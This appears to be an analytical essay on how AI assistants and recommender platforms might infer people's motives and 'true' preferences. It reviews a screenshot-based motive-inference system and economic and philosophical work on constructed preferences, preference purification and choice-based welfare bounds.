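Zhao and colleagues want AI systems to work out why people do things as well as what they do, and present their system as a response to the inversion problem. A student who asks a chatbot to do her homework may be short of time but still want to learn the subject. An assistant that considered only her request would do the homework, whereas one that understood her motive might set aside time in her calendar for studying.

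Behavior latticing infers a person's motives from small observations. In the tested version, software takes screenshots of a person's computer for several days. One language model describes what the person did, and a second groups each day's descriptions and proposes motives that might explain each group. The second model then does the same with the motives from different days, looking for those that recur.

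The same observation can belong to several groups and support a different motive in each. Juggling administrative tasks suggests a habit of taking on too much if the person has also volunteered for extra duties, but procrastination if she has left important work unfinished. This is an everyday case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and the system relies on the language model to judge which motives are plausible. Those judgments presumably come from human writing, so they may reflect many of people's shared assumptions about each other, along with their prejudices.

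In the first evaluation, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. They then gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, to statements about themselves. The statements came from the new system and from an earlier one that mostly reports facts.

| Question | Latticing | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Does this reveal something important about who I am? | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is this accurate? | 1.30 | 1.72 |

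People judged the new statements to be clearly deeper. Accuracy probably fell slightly, though the size of the loss is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not suffer, because the gap of 0.42 was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a test with nine participants could miss a real loss.

People may also be poor judges of such statements. They tend to accept vague descriptions of their character as strikingly accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. The system may have found something true, or it may have written something most people would recognise in themselves. To check, researchers could mix in statements based on another participant's screen and see whether people rated their own higher.

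The second evaluation tested whether knowing someone's motives makes an assistant more useful. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent offered to take for them. Half of the actions drew on the inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, actions based on motives scored 4.60 for meeting the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the others. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

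If people had rated only immediate usefulness, the two assistants would have looked identical, which supports asking about needs separately. But people were mostly rating proposals before living with the results. For example, an offer to protect study time may sound as if it meets a deep need, but the student may still cancel that time every week.

Some of the system's mistakes were about what people ought to want. It flagged as a problem that one participant spent time cooking with friends that he could have spent on research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not think anything was wrong, though he briefly wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" The language model was instructed to look for behaviour that is in tension or contradictory, which may have encouraged this. Another participant said that the system had observed her only during a holiday and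 had described who she was that week.

The cook's case shows why it matters who supplies the normative assumptions. The screenshots recorded his cooking and his research correctly. The system added the judgement that research should come first, and he could reject that judgement because he could read it. A recommender with the same judgement built into its ranking formula would have shown him fewer recipes without telling him why.

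## Whether there is a true preference to measure

The man whose assistant flagged his cooking as a problem could dismiss the judgement because he knew how he wanted to spend his evenings. Another user might have had no view until the assistant raised the matter, and formed one while reading. There are three different objections to the idea of measuring a true preference, and they are easy to confuse:

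- People have true preferences, but nobody can observe them.
- People often have no preference until somebody asks, and then build one out of whatever the question brings to mind.
- People want one thing when they deliberate and another when they don't, and nothing makes the deliberate wish the true one.

If preferences exist but are hidden, a platform needs better evidence of them. If people form preferences on the spot, there is sometimes no existing preference to measure. And if deliberation has no special authority, a platform could know exactly what a user would choose on reflection and still not know whether to give it to her.

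### Preferences nobody can observe

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can measure a true preference, but that alone is not a strong reason to give up. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Nobody can see a customer's wish to pay less, yet few people would object to calling the more expensive choice a mistake. Even Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who reject most inferences of this kind in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept this example.

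The inference works because prices rank the tariffs regardless of what the customer thinks of them. Platforms have a few similar cases, such as the same film with and without advertisements. But no such ranking exists between a documentary and a comedy, so the platform has to assume something about how the user chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such an assumption, behaviour is consistent with any goal.

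### Preferences people build while answering

In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran an experiment with coffee mugs, which Infante and colleagues describe. Some students chose between a mug and each of several sums of money. Others received a mug as a gift and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups faced the same outcomes, a mug or some money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. So at a price of $5, the typical chooser would take the money and the typical seller would keep the mug.

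The usual explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and a seller sees giving up the mug as a loss. That explains the gap but doesn't show which figure is right. Being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people contradicted their own answers in experiments with gambles. Given, say, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, many people choose the likely win but put a higher price on the unlikely one. They seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the amount of money when naming a price. A researcher who asked only one of the two questions would find a clear preference, without learning that the other question produces the opposite one.

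The same thing could happen on a platform when a user picks a comedy over a documentary but gives the documentary more stars. Anwar and colleagues explain such cases by assuming that each item has two fixed values for the user, enrichment and temptation, which she weighs differently when she rates and when she chooses. The same ratings and clicks also fit the view that people construct their preferences. On that view, the user has no underlying fixed values and forms one preference when she rates and another when she chooses.

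Some people don't notice when they get the option they turned down. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly swapped them. People detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. This is good evidence that people can lose track of what they chose within moments, but weaker evidence that they had no preference, because someone may like one jam better and still have a poor memory for taste.

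Some preferences are much more settled than these. Someone who wants milk in the house knows it without being asked a cleverly worded question. A platform can test how settled a preference is by asking for it in several ways, such as a choice, a rating and a request. If the answers agree, the preference is stable enough to act on, however it came about, but if they keep changing with the question, collecting more of them won't reveal a true preference.

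### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists treat answers that change with the question as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply it to a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she should pick the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgement. Thaler and Sunstein take that judgement to be what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

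The deliberate preference is a more modest version of the same idea. Infante and colleagues think the idea assumes a second, perfectly rational person inside the real one, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. Purification is an attempt to find out what this inner person wants. They object that no psychological theory explains how the inner person reasons, or why that reasoning would always produce consistent preferences.

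They illustrate this with Joe, an ordinary man who takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may find no fact that settles how much health a given pleasure is worth. If he has no decisive reason to choose either, he can take whichever is at the front, just as Joe would, without making an error. The director could not then learn what Joe "really" prefers from SuperReasoner's choice.

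If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking where his reasons ran out, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

The same paper retells how the statistician Leonard Savage corrected his own preferences. Savage considered two choices between gambles, which he later described as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

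| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |

At first he preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. The table shows why this troubled him. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks from a pair, so only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4. He then asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he would not, and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3.

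Savage's theory required him to change one of his two answers but didn't determine which. He could have kept gamble 4 and switched to gamble 2. He decided by consulting his taste on a third question, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this particular reasoning led to the one correct answer. His reflection may have created a preference instead of revealing one he already had.

They also think that identifying the inner agent with System 2 doesn't help. If the automatic processes of System 1 evolved first, they must once have worked without System 2. System 2 may have been added later to support them when they run into difficulty, so it need not be able to make every decision by itself.

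This is a strong argument against assuming that enough thought always produces an answer. It is weaker when the person objects to her own behaviour. Joe feels no conflict about the cake, but someone who sets a limit on a video app and exceeds it every night does feel conflict. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail, but they are more sceptical about using one for everyday inconsistencies.

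Hausman defends purification without mentioning two systems. He defines a preference as a judgement about which option is better, made after thinking about everything one considers relevant, so someone who agrees that the cake's position is irrelevant can't prefer it merely because it is at the front. But Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning always yields a ranking, so his definition doesn't supply the missing ranking. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden later acknowledge, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

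A more recent defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, drops the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purifying someone's preferences would then mean making them coherent, without assuming a hidden reasoner who already holds the coherent ones. This answers the complaint about psychology, but there can be more than one way to make the same preferences coherent. For example, a student would be consistent if they valued a mug at $3 however the question was worded, or if they always valued it at $7.

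Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign a single home address to someone who has two or none. She does this to make the data fit her model, without believing that the address is the person's real home. A platform could likewise treat the deliberate preference as a simplified summary that it needs in order to rank anything. It would then have to stop claiming that users who click on something else are making a mistake.

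### When reflection misleads

Even if people do have settled preferences, thinking about them may not reveal them. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. A second study compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. Some of these students analysed their reasons, and others had to evaluate every attribute of every course.

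JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* summarises for students the suggested explanation that introspection draws people's attention to salient but irrelevant features. A listener who has to explain why she likes a song may talk about the lyrics because they are easier to put into words than the melody. If she then rates the song by its lyrics, her rating will be less accurate even though she has thought about it more.

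Experts are an odd standard for taste, because a student who likes a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made an error. The comparison is informative mainly because students who didn't analyse their reasons gave ratings close to the experts', so the analysis seems to have disrupted a consistent pattern. The jam study also had only 49 students, which makes it weak evidence without independent repetitions.

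Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) write that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons isn't in itself harmful, and that one could argue the new attitude is better informed and less impulsive. But they claim that such changes can have bad consequences, because people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences anyway.

The finding is about listing reasons, which is one kind of reflection. Having more time, being in a calm mood or choosing a week ahead may not have the same effect. A platform that surveys its users should therefore ask whether they want more of something before it asks why. It could also ask a random half for their reasons first, then ask everyone again a week later whether they want more. If the people who gave reasons first were more likely to have changed their minds, the platform should trust the answers given without them.

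### Monday's plan and Friday's choice

A platform that follows watchlists and time limits puts a person's earlier choices ahead of her later ones. The main argument for doing so is that when she chooses on Monday between an extra episode on Friday and rest on Saturday, both are in the future, so present bias doesn't affect her choice.

But choosing in advance can distort her judgement too, because on Monday she doesn't feel how drained she will be after a week's work, or how much she will want to laugh. Advance choices can also depend on how people feel when they make them. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, people who chose while hungry picked more unhealthy snacks for the following week. Infante and colleagues argue that the time of day when people choose is no reason to want a different snack seven days later, but that this doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the more rational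 choice.

It would help to ask her again on Saturday. If she planned on Monday to sleep on Friday night, watched the episode instead and still thinks on Saturday that she should have slept, Friday's choice conflicts with what she wanted both before and after. If she is glad she watched it, her plan was probably too strict. A plan followed by regret is a better reason to overrule Friday's choice than the plan alone, though it isn't proof, because she doesn't have to go through an evening without the episode on either Monday or Saturday.

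### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. He thought that people make some desires more truly their own by endorsing them on reflection, and he described an unwilling addict as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown uses this distinction to argue that current recommender systems frustrate the desires that users endorse.

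People can deliberately act on a desire they don't endorse. One of Brown's examples is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She may plan every working day with care, but she doesn't endorse the wish behind her choices. The habitual newspaper reader, by contrast, may act without thought on a wish she does endorse. If second-order desires are the right target, a platform that only filters out automatic behaviour will keep some behaviour the user disowns and discard some that she values.

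Brown claims that behaviour can't reveal these desires. A user may have stopped on a video only because her husband had started talking to her. This is convincing for viewing time, but an experiment Brown cites, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, shows that the general claim is too strong. Most people in the experiment kept using limits on their apps without being paid to. Setting a limit is a behaviour, and it is hard to explain unless people want their later desires to have less influence. It is still imperfect evidence, as someone may set a limit to please a parent.

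Behaviour can even reveal a preference before the person is aware of it. Brown recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If Netflix had asked her beforehand what she wanted to watch, she probably wouldn't have mentioned them. But the recommendations could have misled her. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees a lot of conservative religious content because of her location, and wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities they rely on.

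It is harder to explain why the second-order desire should take priority. Someone with a strict upbringing may enjoy dancing and wish that she didn't, and it isn't obvious that the wish is more truly hers than the enjoyment. Brown argues that authenticity also requires people to understand themselves, so that they form second-order desires that suit them. That is reasonable, but it means a wish to change isn't authoritative just because it is second-order. Brown also accepts that people construct some of these desires. For example, the lawyer might start wanting to paint only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law.

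### Ranking only where choices agree

In 2009, the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to rank options without looking for a true preference behind people's choices. Their paper, *Beyond revealed preference*, ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Changes in wording, timing or display don't matter if she makes the same choice every time. Where her choices conflict, the two options stay unranked. Under weak assumptions the rankings never form a circle, so an economist can use them to compare policies.

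Suppose someone values a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. Under both wordings she picks the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug, so the mug ranks above $3 and below $8. At $5 her choice depends on the wording, so the method does not rank the mug against $5.

Bernheim explains that this framework defines welfare by choice, not by well-being or underlying objectives. It avoids the problem of hidden preferences by making no claim about them. It also handles constructed preferences well, since it gives no answer in many cases where an answer might be an artefact of the question. In the 2008 working paper, Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion is "not universally discerning".

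Bernheim and Rangel's method can't rank two options when a person has chosen each over the other, as when someone orders fruit for next week but takes crisps when the trolley arrives. This is a problem for platforms, where a user may choose the documentary on Monday and the comedy on Friday. The method allows an analyst to discard "suspect" choices, such as those people make when something impairs their attention or their ability to carry out a plan. If the analyst discards Friday's choice, the documentary wins, but only because she has already decided that choices under temptation don't count. She therefore still has to judge whether deliberate choices should take priority.

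### What consistent choosers show

Bernheim and Rangel's method also requires data on each person's choices under every wording or display, but most records show each person only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) provides a way to use such records when people choose between two options.

Suppose a platform shows options A and B in random order, and 70% of users choose A when it comes first, but only 40% do when it comes second. If coming first never makes anybody less likely to choose an option, the 40% who choose A in second place would also have chosen it in first place. Likewise, the 30% who choose B when A comes first would choose B in either order. The remaining 30% choose whichever option comes first. The platform can't tell which group a user belongs to, but it knows the size of each group.

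Of the 70% who would choose the same option in either order, 40 out of 70, or 57%, prefer A. The other 30% might all prefer B or all prefer A, so the share of all users who prefer A lies between 40% and 70%. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- The order doesn't change which option people prefer.
- The order each user sees is unrelated to her tastes, as when the platform assigns it at random.
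- People who would choose the same option in either order prefer that option.
- The order pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| What the platform assumes | Share of all users who prefer A |
|---|---|
| All four assumptions | 40% to 70% |
| All four, and users swayed by the order have the same tastes as the rest | 57% |
| The order may push different people in opposite directions | 10% to 100% |
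| Half of those who always choose A would choose B on reflection, and everyone else's consistent choices are sound | 20% to 50% |

If order can push people in opposite directions, a majority for the same option in both orders proves little about what most users prefer. If 45% choose A in one order and 40% choose A in the other, a majority chooses B each time. Yet up to 85% of users could prefer A, because the 45% and the 40% could be entirely different people, each group choosing B only when the order pushes them towards it.

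Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large firm that, in April 1998, began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. When employees had to sign up, 49% joined, and after the change 86% did. About 63% of employees would therefore have made the same choice under either rule, and 78% of those preferred to join. Among all employees, the share who preferred to join was between 49% and 86%. In groups where a larger share of employees chose consistently, a larger share of those consistent employees preferred to join, which suggests that employees who followed the default were somewhat less likely to prefer joining. Adjusting for pay, age, sex and race gives an estimate of 75% for all employees. A different model, in which people follow the default when little is at stake for them, gives 69%.

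A platform can also learn about the people who follow the frame by making some of them less susceptible to it. Goldin and Reck suggest varying factors such as time pressure or mental load. In one of their invented examples, 40% of users agree to share their data when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. Suppose these users are in a hurry, and with more time the figures are 45% and 50%. The proportion who choose consistently then rises from 75% to 95%. The additional 20% is made up of 5% of all users who share their data and 15% who don't. Only a quarter of the newly consistent users therefore prefer to share, compared with 53% of those who were consistent even in a hurry.

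These methods do much to deal with hidden preferences. Goldin and Reck point out that they also suit someone who thinks that people swayed by the order have no real preference, since she can stop at the 57% and leave those people out. But the methods don't show that consistent choices deserve respect. If an employee stays out of the pension plan under both rules because she gives too little weight to her old age, she still counts as preferring to stay out. If A is a gossip video that 40% of users can't resist wherever it appears, those users count as preferring gossip.

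To detect that bias, a platform would need data on the choices users make in advance as well as those they make on the night. Even then, Goldin and Reck note that an analyst could judge welfare by either the short-term or the long-term view. Their method works with both, so it can't be used to decide between them.

### An interval that more data does not shrink

Kleinberg and colleagues argue, more practically, that inference can be useful without being perfect, as the correction for position bias in search results showed. Where a platform can't determine what a user wants, it can report a "psychological uncertainty interval", a range of preferences that fit her behaviour given what psychologists know.

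They don't give a method for calculating one, but Goldin and Reck's bounds can serve as an example. If the platform had tested each order on 1,000 users, ordinary sampling error would widen the range from 40–70% to about 37–73%. With a million users in each group, the sampling error would nearly vanish, but the range would still be 40–70%. Only a further assumption or a different kind of evidence, such as a survey or an advance choice, could narrow it.

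A wide interval can still settle a decision. Suppose users would endorse between 70% and 85% of the time they spend on gardening videos, and between 20% and 60% of the time they spend on celebrity quarrels. If the platform wants to maximise that share, it can rank gardening higher without knowing either figure exactly. If cooking videos came out at 50% to 80%, the platform could see from the overlap with gardening where a survey was worth paying for.

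This is a good answer to the worry that preferences are hidden. The interval is harder to interpret when people build their preferences as they answer, because there may be no true value inside it. Its width then measures how much the answer changes with the question. That is still worth knowing, but a platform shouldn't treat the midpoint as its best guess at what the user wants.

Before calculating an interval, somebody has to decide whether a user's deliberate wish should count for more, because the interval can't show that. She may want 20 to 30 minutes of videos on Friday judging by what she chooses on Monday, but 60 to 90 judging by what she chooses on Friday night. Merging these into a range of 20 to 90 minutes would make a disagreement about which of her wishes should count look like a shortage of data. The platform could instead show her both estimates and ask which she wants it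 to follow, though her answer may also depend on when it asks.

Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without asking what preferences lie behind their choices. A platform that took this view would offer several feeds and make it easy to switch between them. Brown mentions a version in which outside organisations, such as a group of universities, would supply their own filters. But the platform would still have to choose which feed people get if they do nothing, just as the cafeteria director has to put something at the front. Many people would keep that feed, just as Meta found that many kept the default setting when it hid the number of likes.
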